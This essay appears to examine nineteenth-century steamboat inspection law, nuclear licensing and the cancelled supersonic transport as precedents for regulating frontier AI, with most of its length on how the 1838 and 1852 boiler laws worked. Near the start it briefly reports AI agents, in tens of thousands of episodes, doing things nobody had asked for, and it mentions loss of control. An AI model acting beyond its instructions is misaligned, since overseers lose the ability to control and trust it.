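# Steamboat inspection, nuclear power and the supersonic transport as precedents for regulating advanced AI

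## What are the three cases, and why are they raised about AI?

Between 1838 and 1971 the United States government dealt differently with three new technologies. It inspected and licensed steamboats, held nuclear energy as a government monopoly before licensing private companies to use it, and stopped paying for a supersonic airliner. People who write about artificial intelligence now cite these decisions as precedents, mostly in arguments over ex ante regulation (rules a company must meet before it uses a technology) as opposed to liability after someone is harmed.

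The AI in question is usually frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People disagree in late 2026 about how to regulate it because the United States still has few rules and signs of trouble are increasing. In *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, Parekh (2026) described developers and outside researchers working through tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. Some commentators, such as Gruver (2026) in *FDR’s lesson for AI regulation*, liken the industry to the largely unregulated finance of the 1930s. Opponents of binding rules expect them to slow development, burden small companies and go out of date within a few years.

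### The three cases

Private owners built the American steamboats, and competition rewarded the fastest boat. Boiler explosions, collisions and fires were common. On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle*, which held the record for the run between Cincinnati and St. Louis, blew up at once just after leaving a landing at Cincinnati. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) puts the dead or missing at about 150 of perhaps 260 to 280 passengers. That year Congress passed its first steamboat law, which was also the first federal safety regulation. It required owners to have their boats inspected and obtain a licence. An Act of 1852 added detailed boiler standards and licences for pilots and engineers, and an Act of 1871 gave the federal Steamboat Inspection Service a central office.

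The public first learned of nuclear energy as a weapon, in August 1945, and the first fear was that other countries would acquire it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government what Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, call a virtual monopoly of the technology, and put a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run nuclear plants. Congress passed it largely because officials dreaded falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union in civilian reactors. A company needed a construction permit and then, once the AEC was satisfied with the finished plant, permission to load fuel and operate. By then the rules were meant to protect against radiation, above all from a reactor accident. The AEC both promoted and regulated the industry until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory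 Commission (NRC) took over regulation.

The third case is the American supersonic transport (SST), an airliner designed to cruise faster than sound, which never flew. From 1963 the federal government paid for most of its development. *U.S. supersonic project set-back* (NZPA-Reuter) described a 300-seat rival to the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. Opponents feared sonic booms, noise on the ground and damage to the ozone layer, and many people, including some in the airlines, doubted that the plane would be profitable. Congress cut off the money in March 1971. By then the government had spent $864 million, according to a wire story in The University Daily Kansan, *SST Funds Severed; Nixon Denounces Move* (1971). President Nixon, who had wanted the project to continue, regretted in his *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (1971)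 that Congress had "declined to continue helping fund this development". His wording was exact, because the votes did not forbid Boeing, the manufacturer, to carry on with private money.

| Case | Who paid for the technology | Had harm already occurred? | What the law controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838–1871 | Private owners | Yes: repeated explosions, fires and collisions | The condition of boats, boilers and safety equipment; from 1852 also who could serve as pilot or engineer |
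| Nuclear energy, 1946–1975 | The federal government; after 1954 utilities also paid to build plants, with federal help | Yes from the bomb; no American commercial reactor existed when Congress opened the field in 1954 | Materials, information and facilities; later the construction and operation of each private reactor |
| Supersonic transport, 1963–1971 | Mostly the federal government | No American SST had flown; test booms over Oklahoma City in 1964 had brought damage complaints | Public money only |

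Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into any one row. Private companies do most of the development, as shipowners once did for steamboats, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, expected them to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. But the gravest harms feared from AI are still largely predictions, which makes it closer to the SST than to steamboat inspection, which followed years of boiler explosions.

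### Why writers on AI cite them

The steamboat laws appeal to lawyers because Congress had to legislate three times. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* compares them with S.B. 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required risk assessments and a means of full shutdown for models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computer operations to train. The second condition is a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a rule applies. Critics predicted that falling prices would soon let developers reach that threshold for less than $100 million and so escape the bill. The comparison with the steamboat laws is largely about such design flaws.

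Writers have drawn quite different policies from the nuclear statutes. The National Interest (2025) argued from the 1954 Act that a country facing a great-power rival needs clear, central rules that encourage commercial development. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treated the same body of law as a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research. Berger (2026), in *Who should hold the keys?*, reported an argument in which the filmmaker Marshall Herskovitz appealed to 1946. Herskovitz said that private companies did much of the building then too, but under federal control, and that the country still led the world. The lesson depends heavily on the year a writer chooses, because the government had control in 1946 but was inviting industry in by 1954.

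Others reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, calls it counter-productive and prefers the Human Genome Project as a model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that governments can control who gets the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for a chain reaction because these materials are scarce, and that AI has no equivalent input, though computing power comes closest.

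Unlike inspection and licensing, the SST bears on technological restraint, which means delaying or forgoing a technology that one could develop or use. In 1971 Congress withdrew support for the American aircraft while Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued with theirs. If that counts as restraint, a legislature has managed it at least once despite foreign competition.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general defence of arguing from history. It resulted from Newsom's request to three senior scholars, in the month of the veto, for advice on governing AI. The report starts from what an international panel of scientists had called the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early on thin evidence may impose useless measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may arrive too late to help. Bommasani and colleagues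 conclude that evidence for policy has to include more than harms already observed. They would add modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and comparison with past cases, which can show who had a stake in a technology, what their incentives were and which policy tools were available.

They support this by remarking that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. That is a good argument for prediction but a weaker one for relying on history. Physicists could foresee the bomb because they had measurements. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that in April 1939 a French team published a count of the neutrons that fission releases, and the number was high enough for a chain reaction. There is no comparable measurement of how likely people are to lose control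 of an AI system, so predictions about that have to rely more on historical cases, which are less exact.

Their main cases are the internet, tobacco and the energy industry. The internet best illustrates the lesson they infer from history, which is that early design choices persist and that a government can easily influence them only for a limited time. The internet's designers built early networks for a small, trusted community. Researchers had pointed out weaknesses in computer security well before 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. By the time the network had become commercial, its security flaws were very hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their comparisons. Seat belts took nearly a decade to go from Volvo's 1959 design to a federal mandate, and they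 doubt that AI will allow so long a debate. Wearing a seat belt also reduces a person's own risk, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society.

### Three uses of a precedent

The nuclear comparison is common enough that Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, could review 43 works that use it. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language journal articles, preprints and policy papers, combining "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace", and then followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation about AI, or only proposed extending existing international agreements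 to particular uses of AI.

The works that passed keep returning to the same differences:

- Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy.
- AI is software, which inspectors find much harder to detect and verify than uranium or a reactor.
- Private companies dominate AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear work.
- AI is developing faster than the institutions that might govern it.
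- No event has produced agreement about the risks of AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb.

How much each of these matters depends on which part of nuclear history is compared with AI. Private ownership separates AI from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, but much less from the power industry after 1954, when utilities financed reactors and applied for licences. Hatz sorts the 43 works into four groups, on early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. She describes the last group, the closest to reactor licensing, as relatively new and quite optimistic about adapting proven frameworks.

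Her main finding is that authors use the comparison for purposes that do not need the two technologies to be closely alike. One such purpose is to borrow concepts. Nuclear strategists developed the idea of mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on critical AI infrastructure deters any one state from trying to dominate through superintelligence. The borrowed term also helps critics say precisely how the two situations differ.

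Precedents also serve as warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled fissionable raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. One group in Hatz's survey blames the impression that the plan would entrench American dominance, and warns against AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. Hatz also counts as warnings the measures that worked for nuclear technology but look unlikely to work for AI. That seems right, but in these cases the history only suggests a measure to consider. The reasons for rejecting it come from an analysis of AI, so a reader who doubts that analysis will learn little from the nuclear record.

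The last use of precedents is to show that a bold measure is conceivable. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 influential people in the United States seriously considered giving up the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, a proposal that would normally have looked naive. Later writers on AI have cited those plans when suggesting international control on a similar scale. Because the plans failed, they show only that governments can discuss such control, not that they can achieve it.

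The survey's selection rules favoured people who had looked to nuclear history for advice about AI and found some, so it is good evidence of how such people use the comparison but not of how often the comparison helps. Hatz did not cover steamboats or the SST, but the same categories fit them. People usually cite the steamboat Act of 1838 as a warning, and the 1971 vote serves most naturally as proof that something is conceivable.

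### The limits of arguing from cases

There are very few cases. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole early history of nuclear control as, to some extent, a single observation, because one large shock could have changed its course. They therefore put less weight on the outcome and more on how officials took in new information, formed beliefs and chose a strategy. They add that historians have written far more about American decisions than about Soviet ones.

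Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened if governments had acted differently. Ord comes closest to getting around this problem, because he can compare the programmes of five major powers that tried to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Even so, he treats the history as another traveller's account of a nearby land and warns against using it as a map. The regulatory cases offer less to compare, because there was no second United States that left its boilers uninspected after 1852 or kept paying Boeing after 1971. Comparing the three cases with one another does not solve the problem, because they differ in who paid, what harm people had seen and which policy instrument was used. If steamboat inspection did better than reactor licensing, for example, any of these differences could be the reason.

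The hardest problem to correct is that writers pick cases whose endings they know. Steamboats attract attention because the disasters led to a lasting inspection service, and the SST does because its opponents won. Writers seldom mention technologies that Congress worried about and then left alone without great harm, because they make a poor story. Bommasani and colleagues tried to be strict by concentrating on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, but identifying such a moment requires a view about what would have happened otherwise. IAPS's *AI-Relevant Regulatory Precedents* instead screened all federal agencies on five measurable features that seemed relevant to AI, in what IAPS describes as the first exercise of its kind. The candidates it found included the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Reserve and the office that regulates commercial space launches.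 But a search of agencies would be unlikely to find a case like the SST, because a project that Congress stops funding leaves no regulator behind.

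## Why did the first steamboat safety law fail?

The Act of 1838 left owners to arrange their own inspections and otherwise relied mostly on punishing people after an explosion. Congress had better advice available. A House committee had drafted a stricter bill in 1832, and by 1836 a study with Treasury funding had tested the main theories of why boilers burst.

### How a boiler came to explode

Boats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and the other western rivers mostly used high-pressure engines, in which steam drives the piston by its own pressure and then escapes into the air. These engines were crude and burned a lot of fuel, but they suited a region where wood was plentiful and money and skill were scarce. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the typical arrangement as a row of up to seven cylindrical boilers, each about 32 feet long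 and 42 inches across and made of riveted quarter-inch wrought iron. A fire burned at one end, and two flues carried the hot gases through the water inside.

The flues stayed cool enough only while water covered them. A pump replaced the water that boiled away, but it ran off the main drive shaft and so stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept their fires burning at landings because raising steam again from cold took valuable time. The water level then fell, and the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal. This is why the great majority of boiler explosions happened at or near docks. The pattern was the same in Britain, where 19 of the 23 steamer explosions cited in a March 1840 report by the Senate Committee on Commerce happened as the vessel was stopping or just as the engines started.

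Western boats had a further weakness, because pipes connected the boilers in each row. When passengers crowded to one side at a landing, the boat tilted and water ran out of the higher boilers into the lower ones. The engineer could not reliably detect this, because he judged the water level by opening small taps on the boiler, and foam could make the reading wrong by as much as six inches. The eventual remedy was a separate pump, known as the "doctor", which fed the boilers even when the boat was standing still. It came into wide use only shortly before 1852.

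Many engineers knew little about steam, and some had apprenticed for only three months. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) recounts a surviving passenger's explanation of why the towboat *Grampus* blew up near New Orleans in 1828. The head engineer had gone to bed, and his assistant fell asleep with a valve closed and the water running low. When he woke, he let cold water into the overheated boilers, and all six exploded.

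### From the *Aetna* to the *Helen McGregor*

Congress first took up steamboat safety after the *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor in May 1824, killing 13 people. Samuel Vinton of Ohio told the House that a country "agitated with terror and dismay" was looking to it for protection. Members considered banning high-pressure engines, but *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, explains that they had little time left in the session and almost no information about boilers. The bill died, and the next year Treasury Secretary William Crawford advised that any law going beyond fines would only do more mischief.

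Several states then passed their own laws, starting with Alabama in 1826. These laws achieved little, according to *Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw, 2008), because they either had little substance or did not cover boats that crossed state lines, which carried most of the traffic. A federal judge later refused to apply Louisiana's law to a boat running between New Orleans and Pittsburgh, a trip through the waters of ten states.

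In February 1830 a boiler burst on the *Helen McGregor* at the Memphis waterfront. Perhaps 60 people died, though White puts the figure at about 40, all of them bystanders on the wharf. The House told Samuel Ingham, by then Treasury Secretary, to investigate. He sent one man to the Atlantic coast and another to the Mississippi Valley, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help either. In August he read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for craftsmen and inventors, was already looking into explosions. Its committee had settled for sending out questionnaires because it could not afford experiments, so Ingham offered to pay for them.

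### The Franklin Institute experiments

Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, supervised the experiments and put their cost at about $1,500. Langlois and colleagues note that historians consider the funding the first federal grant for scientific research. *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, a book about the 1838 law, makes the narrower claim that the experiments were the first technical investigation with federal funding.

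Between 1831 and 1836 one group studied steam and explosions while another measured the strength of boiler metals at high temperatures. The first group built a small glass boiler with brass ends and a larger iron one in a brick furnace, and fitted both with thermometers and gauges. They also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry outside the city. Their results contradicted three popular theories:

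- Some people believed that a hot boiler split water into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. The experimenters found that water did not decompose in this way.
- Others thought that water entering a boiler full of very hot steam flashed into vapour and sent the pressure soaring. In the tests the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added.
- Western steamboat men held that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. In the quarry, a boiler exploded after the pressure had risen gradually.

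The last result was the most useful to a legislator. If a slow rise in pressure can burst a boiler, an inspector can prevent explosions by testing how much pressure each boiler can bear and setting a limit well below it. The experimenters also examined a device that French law already required, a plug of soft alloy meant to melt as a warning when the boiler got too hot. Steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy and made the plug unreliable, so Bache enclosed the alloy in a tube.

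The Franklin Institute delivered its report on explosions in 1836 and a second, on materials, in 1837. The institute recommended inspecting and certifying boilers, setting minimum standards for equipment, operation and crews, and penalising those who broke the rules. The explosion study was serialised in the institute's own journal but otherwise appeared in only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. Congress was also slow to absorb it, and in 1840 the Senate committee still blamed explosions partly on spray flashing into steam in an overheated boiler.

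### Did constitutional doubts delay the law?

While the experiments were going on, a select committee of the House drafted the bill of 1832. It would have required a licence for every steamboat and a hydrostatic test of the boilers every three months, in which an inspector would fill each boiler with water and pump it to three times the permitted pressure to see whether it held. The bill also obliged engineers to keep the pump running while the boat was stopped, which addressed the main cause of explosions. But the committee doubted that its measures would work and did not press for them, and the bill did not pass. Presidents Jackson and Van Buren both asked for legislation. The Senate passed a bill early in 1838, but the House resisted it until the *Moselle* blew up that April.

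The *Moselle* exploded at a landing, as was common, just after picking up a party of immigrants. White writes that a rival had recently come close to matching its speed, and the captain wanted to protect the boat's reputation. Observers noticed an unusual amount of steam, and one man left the boat in protest. White counts 81 dead, well below other estimates.

Historians disagree about why Congress took fourteen years. John G. Burke, a historian of technology, argued in a 1966 article that Americans of the time accepted a government that promoted industry but not one that restrained it, and that doubts about federal power over private property delayed legislation. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a student paper at Harvard Law School, agrees and calls those doubts the most serious obstacle Congress faced.

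Mashaw checked the documents behind this account and found little to support it. The 1832 committee's report briefly questioned at the start whether Congress could prescribe how boats should be built, but most of its doubts were practical. John G. Burke had also written that steamboat men told Ingham's investigators the government had no right to interfere. Ingham's letter to Congress mentions their refusal to cooperate but not this argument. The third piece of evidence was an objection by Senator Thomas Hart Benton in 1833. Mashaw finds it unclear what Benton was objecting to, and the Senate voted down his amendment. Another legal historian, David Currie, found that nobody in either house raised a constitutional question about the steamboat laws. Such a question was hard to raise after 1824, when the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gibbons v. Ogden* that the power to regulate commerce covered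 navigation.

Mashaw has much better evidence on the constitutional point, but it does not show that Congress was willing to act. Daniel Webster reported hearing a fellow member say, "Let the Government attend to its own business", which someone with no doubts about federal power could easily have said. Dislike of interference and ignorance about boilers together seem enough to explain the delay.

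### Inspection under the 1838 Act

*An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on July 7, 1838. From October, a steamboat needed a new federal licence to carry goods or passengers. The penalty for running without one was $500, half of which went to the informer. The owner had to give inspection certificates to the customs officer at the boat's home port, every year for the hull and every six months for the boilers.

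To get an inspection, the owner or master applied to the federal district judge, who named one or more "skilled and competent" people with no stake in making steam engines or boilers. The owner paid each inspector five dollars for the hull and five for the boilers. The inspector certified the age of the boat or boilers and gave an opinion on whether they were sound and fit for use. The Act did not define "sound" or require a hydrostatic test, and it did not oblige the customs officer to refuse a licence if the opinion was unfavourable.

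The fullest account of the 1838 Act's failure came on December 30, 1848, from Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents (not the historian). The Senate had asked him whether changing patent law might prevent explosions. Inventors had by then patented more than 400 safety devices, and after an exhaustive survey Commissioner Burke answered that neither patent law nor any device would solve the problem. He then passed on complaints about the Act from customs collectors and others.

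He reported that judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people who applied to be inspectors. The Act relied on one person being able to judge both a hull and a boiler, but hardly anyone could. A captain with a bad boiler could therefore pick an inspector who knew only about hulls. Boats also passed through many judges' districts, so captains could choose the most lenient inspector, and inspectors who wanted the five dollars had a reason to be lenient.

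The Senate committee had already found in 1840 that some inspectors issued certificates without going aboard, relying on the master's word that everything was in order. The Act provided no punishment for this, not even removal from office. Even conscientious inspectors could miss a weak boiler, since rivets forced through badly aligned holes could weaken it without leaving any visible sign. Only a test under internal pressure would reveal the damage, and inspectors seldom carried one out because the law did not require it.

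The law's few rules about how to run a boat were also flawed. Section 7 required the crew to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. But the pump stopped too, so the escaping steam used up water that was not being replaced and uncovered the flues sooner. The Senate committee mixed this objection with its mistaken theory about spray, but the loss of water was dangerous regardless of that theory. The 1832 bill's rule about the pump had come closer to the right answer.

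Another section required iron rods or chains in place of the ropes that linked the steering wheel to the rudder, because fire could burn through rope. In January 1840 the *Lexington* caught fire in Long Island Sound. Its pilot turned the wheel towards the shore, about four miles off, and the steering rope gave way. About 150 people died. The pilot, one of four survivors, testified that the boat had iron rods along most of its length but still had rope around the wheel, and that he had never seen a boat steered entirely by rods and chains. Congress dropped the requirement in 1843 because the ironwork made boats hard to manoeuvre. The *Lexington* fire accounts for most of the roughly 200 deaths that the Senate committee counted over the previous year. That total was above the earlier average, but it is weak evidence about boilers. The committee thought the Act had done some good, but Langlois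 and colleagues, working from later and better data, found no effect on explosions.

### Punishment and liability

Under the Act, any captain, engineer, pilot or other crew member whose negligence caused a death was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour. Commissioner Burke found only 18 federal prosecutions under the Act in its first decade. Eight ended in acquittal or dismissal and one was undecided. Nine people were convicted, but six of them had their penalties wholly or partly remitted. Burke's informants blamed juries, which they said would not convict a man of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness.

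Owners had to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", but nobody examined or licensed engineers. Commissioner Burke considered the rule completely ineffective. An owner who ignored it became liable if the boiler exploded or the machinery failed. Mashaw says this liability covered injured people as well as property, but the relevant section of the law mentions only passengers' property.

The last section offered more to injured passengers. In a lawsuit against the owners, a burst boiler counted as prima facie evidence of negligence, so the court presumed negligence unless the owner could disprove it. Commissioner Burke thought this amounted to absolute liability. An explosion could easily destroy the evidence that might have cleared the owner, as when the *Teche* blew up in 1825 and left no trace of the cause. Burke had heard that the rule was driving respectable owners out of the business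 and leaving it to less responsible ones, but he gave no count of those who had left. Yet Langlois and colleagues found that few passengers ever sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Both could be true, since a rule that threatens only owners with something to lose will tend to drive those owners out.

Steamboat owners had long argued that self-interest made them careful enough without a law. The Senate committee replied in 1840 that most owners were groups of investors who left agents to run their boats, and that the agents expected the owners to judge them by the dividends. Insurance also reduced the owners' losses in an accident without making passengers safer. The committee proposed hydrostatic tests, licences for engineers and penalties for false certificates, but Congress did not adopt a comparable scheme for twelve years.

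Commissioner Burke agreed about the engineers. He wanted compulsory training and a strict examination, like the one for army and navy doctors, and remarked that a bad engineer could kill many more people at once than a bad doctor. An association of steamboat engineers in Cincinnati had asked for much the same in 1844, and that January a member of the House had introduced a bill to amend the 1838 Act by setting qualifications for engineers on high-pressure boats. Otherwise Burke did not want more elaborate regulation. He preferred to let the heirs of dead passengers sue and to make shareholders in steamboat companies personally liable, and he expected insurers to insist on safer boats. He was probably wrong about the insurers, because they had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions by 1842. When Congress rewrote the law in 1852, it licensed engineers as he had urged, but it rejected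 his reliance on lawsuits and put salaried federal inspectors in charge.

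## How did federal steamboat inspection work after 1852?

The U.S. Congress passed the second steamboat law on August 30, 1852, as an amendment to the 1838 Act. It had 43 sections, compared with 13 in the original, and nearly all of its safety rules applied only to steamers carrying passengers. The customs collector now had to refuse a licence until he had "satisfactory evidence" that the boat met every provision. That evidence came from a pair of federal inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers.

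The Act gave each of 25 customs districts a pair of inspectors, known as a local board. The customs collector, the federal district judge and a supervising inspector jointly chose them, and the Treasury Secretary had to approve the choice. Their pay ranged from $200 to $2,000 a year, depending on how much work Congress expected in the district (Short 1922, *Steamboat-Inspection Service*). Owners' fees went to the Treasury, so an inspector no longer earned more by passing more boats.

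### A passenger boat under the Act

For a new boat, the iron manufacturer had to stamp every boiler plate with his name, the place of manufacture, the quality of the iron and whether he had hammered it. Anyone who built a steamboat boiler from unstamped iron forfeited $500, and counterfeiting a stamp could bring two years in prison. The inspectors also had to satisfy themselves that the iron was as good as iron made with charcoal. Mashaw found that the Treasury did not send manufacturers instructions on stamping until February 1853, some weeks after the law took effect. In later years, the supervising inspectors often complained about fraudulent stamps, which they had no power to prevent.

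The Act also regulated the water supply, whose failure at landings had caused most explosions. It required enough feed water to keep the level at least four inches above the flues whether or not the boat was moving. In practice, boats needed a separate pump such as the "doctor" to do this. An engineer who carelessly let the water fall below three inches faced a $100 fine, and if an explosion followed, he could also go to prison for six to eighteen months.

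Each boiler needed enough safety valves in good working order. The 1852 Act's section on inspection allowed inspectors to put one valve beyond the crew's control if they thought safety required it, though Mashaw describes a stricter requirement for two valves, with one locked in a steel grate. In 1866 the U.S. Congress made a locked valve compulsory, requiring every steamer to have an extra valve, secured by the inspector and set to open at no more than two pounds per square inch (psi) above the permitted pressure. Inspectors locked a valve because a crew in a hurry could weigh down an ordinary one, although the 1852 Act punished this with a $200 fine and up to eighteen months in prison.

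The rest of the inspection dealt mainly with fire and drowning. Woodwork had to be at least eighteen inches from hot metal unless air or water separated them well enough to prevent ignition. A large boat had to carry three fire pumps, with hoses two-thirds as long as the boat. Every steamer needed a life preserver or float for each passenger, but inspectors could excuse river steamers from carrying more than one lifeboat.

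If the boat passed, both inspectors swore to a detailed certificate and sent it to the collector. If it failed, they had to give their reasons in writing, and no other board could inspect the boat until the owner had dealt with the inspectors' objections. This stopped captains from looking for a more lenient inspector in the next port.

The boat also needed licensed pilots and engineers. Anyone who worked as one without a licence, or employed someone who did, forfeited $100. The local board judged an engineer on his "character, habits of life, knowledge, and experience". Congress did not adopt the compulsory training and strict examination that Commissioner Burke had wanted. According to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, the inspectors examined each pilot on the particular waterway where he meant to work. Licences lasted a year, and the board could revoke them for negligence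 or lack of skill.

Inspectors were also supposed to check boats as they came and went. If they found a defect, they could order repairs, and an owner who ignored the order was liable for any resulting harm to passengers and their baggage.

### The hydrostatic test

The Act based its standard on a common type of boiler, 42 inches in diameter and made of new quarter-inch iron plate. Inspectors could allow this boiler a working pressure of up to 110 psi. They tested it with water at one and a half times the working pressure, or 165 psi, before it went into service and every year afterwards. An owner could ask for a lower test pressure but then had to accept a lower working pressure.

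Pressure inside a cylinder pulls its wall apart. When the wall is thin, the pull on each square inch of metal, called the stress, is given by a simple formula:

stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness

The standard boiler has a radius of 21 inches and a wall a quarter of an inch thick. At its working pressure of 110 psi, the stress in the wall is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 psi. At the test pressure of 165 psi, the stress rises to 165 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 13,860 psi. These calculations assume a wall of solid plate and ignore the weakening effect of riveted seams.

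Inspectors had to rate other high-pressure boilers by their strength compared with this standard. If they held the stress at 9,240 psi, a 48-inch boiler with the same plate could work at up to 96 psi, and a 42-inch boiler whose walls had corroded to three-sixteenths of an inch could work at up to about 82 psi. For low-pressure boilers, the Act allowed a working pressure of up to three-quarters of the test pressure.

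Water makes the test safe because it hardly compresses. At 165 psi it shrinks by only about one part in two thousand, so it stores very little energy, and the pressure drops sharply as soon as a seam opens and a little water escapes. A working boiler is far more dangerous because its water is well above the normal boiling point. When the boiler bursts, the pressure drops and some of that water flashes into steam, which takes up roughly 1,600 times as much room as the water did.

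The Franklin Institute had recommended testing boilers at three times their working pressure, and Mashaw could find no scientific reason for halving that to one and a half times. The lower figure left much less margin for wear between inspections. A boiler that barely passed would burst in ordinary use after losing a third of its strength, rather than two-thirds under the Institute's test. A cold test also could not show how a flue would behave if the water level fell and the fire overheated the metal, so the rules on feed water and engineers mattered at least as much as the test.

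### The Board of Supervising Inspectors

Nine supervising inspectors, each responsible for one region, oversaw the local boards. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent, and they earned $1,500 a year. Together they formed the Board of Supervising Inspectors, which had to meet at least once a year to make rules for its members and the local boards. It first met in Washington in October 1852 and had a substantial set of rules ready when the Act took effect on January 1, 1853.

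Some rules filled gaps in the Act. Congress had told inspectors to certify how many passengers some boats could carry, but not how to calculate the number. The Board asked the Attorney General whether it could make a rule about this, and two days later he replied that it would be prudent to do so. The resulting rules set the floor space for each passenger and the size of berths. Other rules went beyond the Act. One, for example, required a notice in every stateroom explaining where the life preservers were and how to use them. The Board also banned inflatable life preservers and tin ones. In 1857 it printed 4,000 copies of its revised rules for pilots, and the supervising inspectors set aside a day to sign every copy.

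In March 1853, the Cincinnati board made what the *Baltimore Sun* reported as the first disciplinary decision under the Act. The steamers *Fall City* and *Pittsburgh* had collided in fog on the Ohio. The inspectors took sworn evidence and found that the crews had tried to avoid the collision, but that the pilots had broken the Board's new rules by not sounding their bells and whistles at least every two minutes. They suspended the pilots' licences only briefly because the rules were still unfamiliar.

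A pilot or engineer who lost his licence, or failed to get one, had thirty days to appeal to the supervising inspector for the district. The supervising inspector examined the case afresh and could overturn the decision. Boat owners had the same right if the local board refused a certificate or ordered repairs.

Mashaw calls the 1852 system a recognisably modern form of health and safety regulation. One expert body made rules, issued licences and decided disputes, much like the regulatory commissions of the 1930s. Unlike the 1838 Act, the new system concentrated on preventing accidents. Mashaw also believes that the 1852 Act was the first national statute to require written reasons for an administrative decision. French boiler regulations had been technically more advanced since 1823, so he argues that if the Act made boats safer, it did so chiefly through its permanent inspectors, who could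 learn from experience and change their rules.

The comparison holds for the Board's powers but less well for its procedures. The Board held no public hearings on proposed rules, and nobody at the time expected a court to review them. It gave the local boards almost no guidance on conducting hearings. It was unusually independent, because the Treasury Secretary could not make its rules or direct its work.

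### The Evans safety guard

The Treasury had more influence over equipment, and used it to promote a device that many engineers hated. The Act required the flues of each high-pressure boiler to carry a piece of soft alloy that would melt and let out steam if the boiler got too hot. In the outer boilers the alloy had to melt at the temperature corresponding to the highest permitted pressure, and in the inner ones at the temperature for ten pounds more. By modern steam tables these temperatures are about 344°F and 350°F for a boiler working at 110 psi, so chemists had to produce alloys that melted reliably at temperatures only a few degrees apart. The Franklin Institute had already found that steam pressure could spoil such alloys, and in 1854 the Board told local inspectors to reject any boiler in which the steam pressed directly on them.

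Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, designed a safety guard that used the alloy as a kind of thermometer and automatically warned the engineer when the boiler became unsafe. According to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008), Evans perfected it in 1850, and the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of boats by 1855. Officials saw it as protection against careless or incompetent engineers.

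Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain who watched the *Knoxville* blow up at New Orleans in December 1850, admired the guard. He reported that the *Knoxville*'s engineer had refused that same day to buy a pamphlet by Evans on explosions, saying that he understood his business. Haldeman urged Congress to require the guard and said he would be willing to stand over boilers fitted with one while anybody tried to blow them up.

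Engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". Bernhardt explains their resistance largely as a defence of their independence and control over their own machinery, and sees the dispute as a contest over who counted as an expert. But he also says the guards apparently did not work well. If so, the engineers had a good technical reason to object, regardless of any concern about their status. They began to oppose the guards openly in 1859, and the guards were abandoned by the early 1860s.

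The Board was less attached to particular inventions. It reviewed many safety devices and recommended some, but made clear that approving one did not rule out others that worked as well. Congress kept the alloy requirement but gradually relaxed it. From 1866 the alloy could melt at up to 445°F, about a hundred degrees above the temperature of steam at 110 psi. The 1871 Act required only that it melt when the water fell too low, so it no longer had to measure pressure.

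### Boats and places outside effective control

Many people in the steamboat trade wanted the law repealed before it had fully taken effect. Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* reported that captains, pilots and engineers had signed a petition saying that too few boats were ready. The magazine considered this an excuse, since owners had had plenty of time to buy lifeboats and valves. In January 1853 Congress allowed inspectors to give a boat ninety more days to comply if its shortcomings were not the owner's fault.

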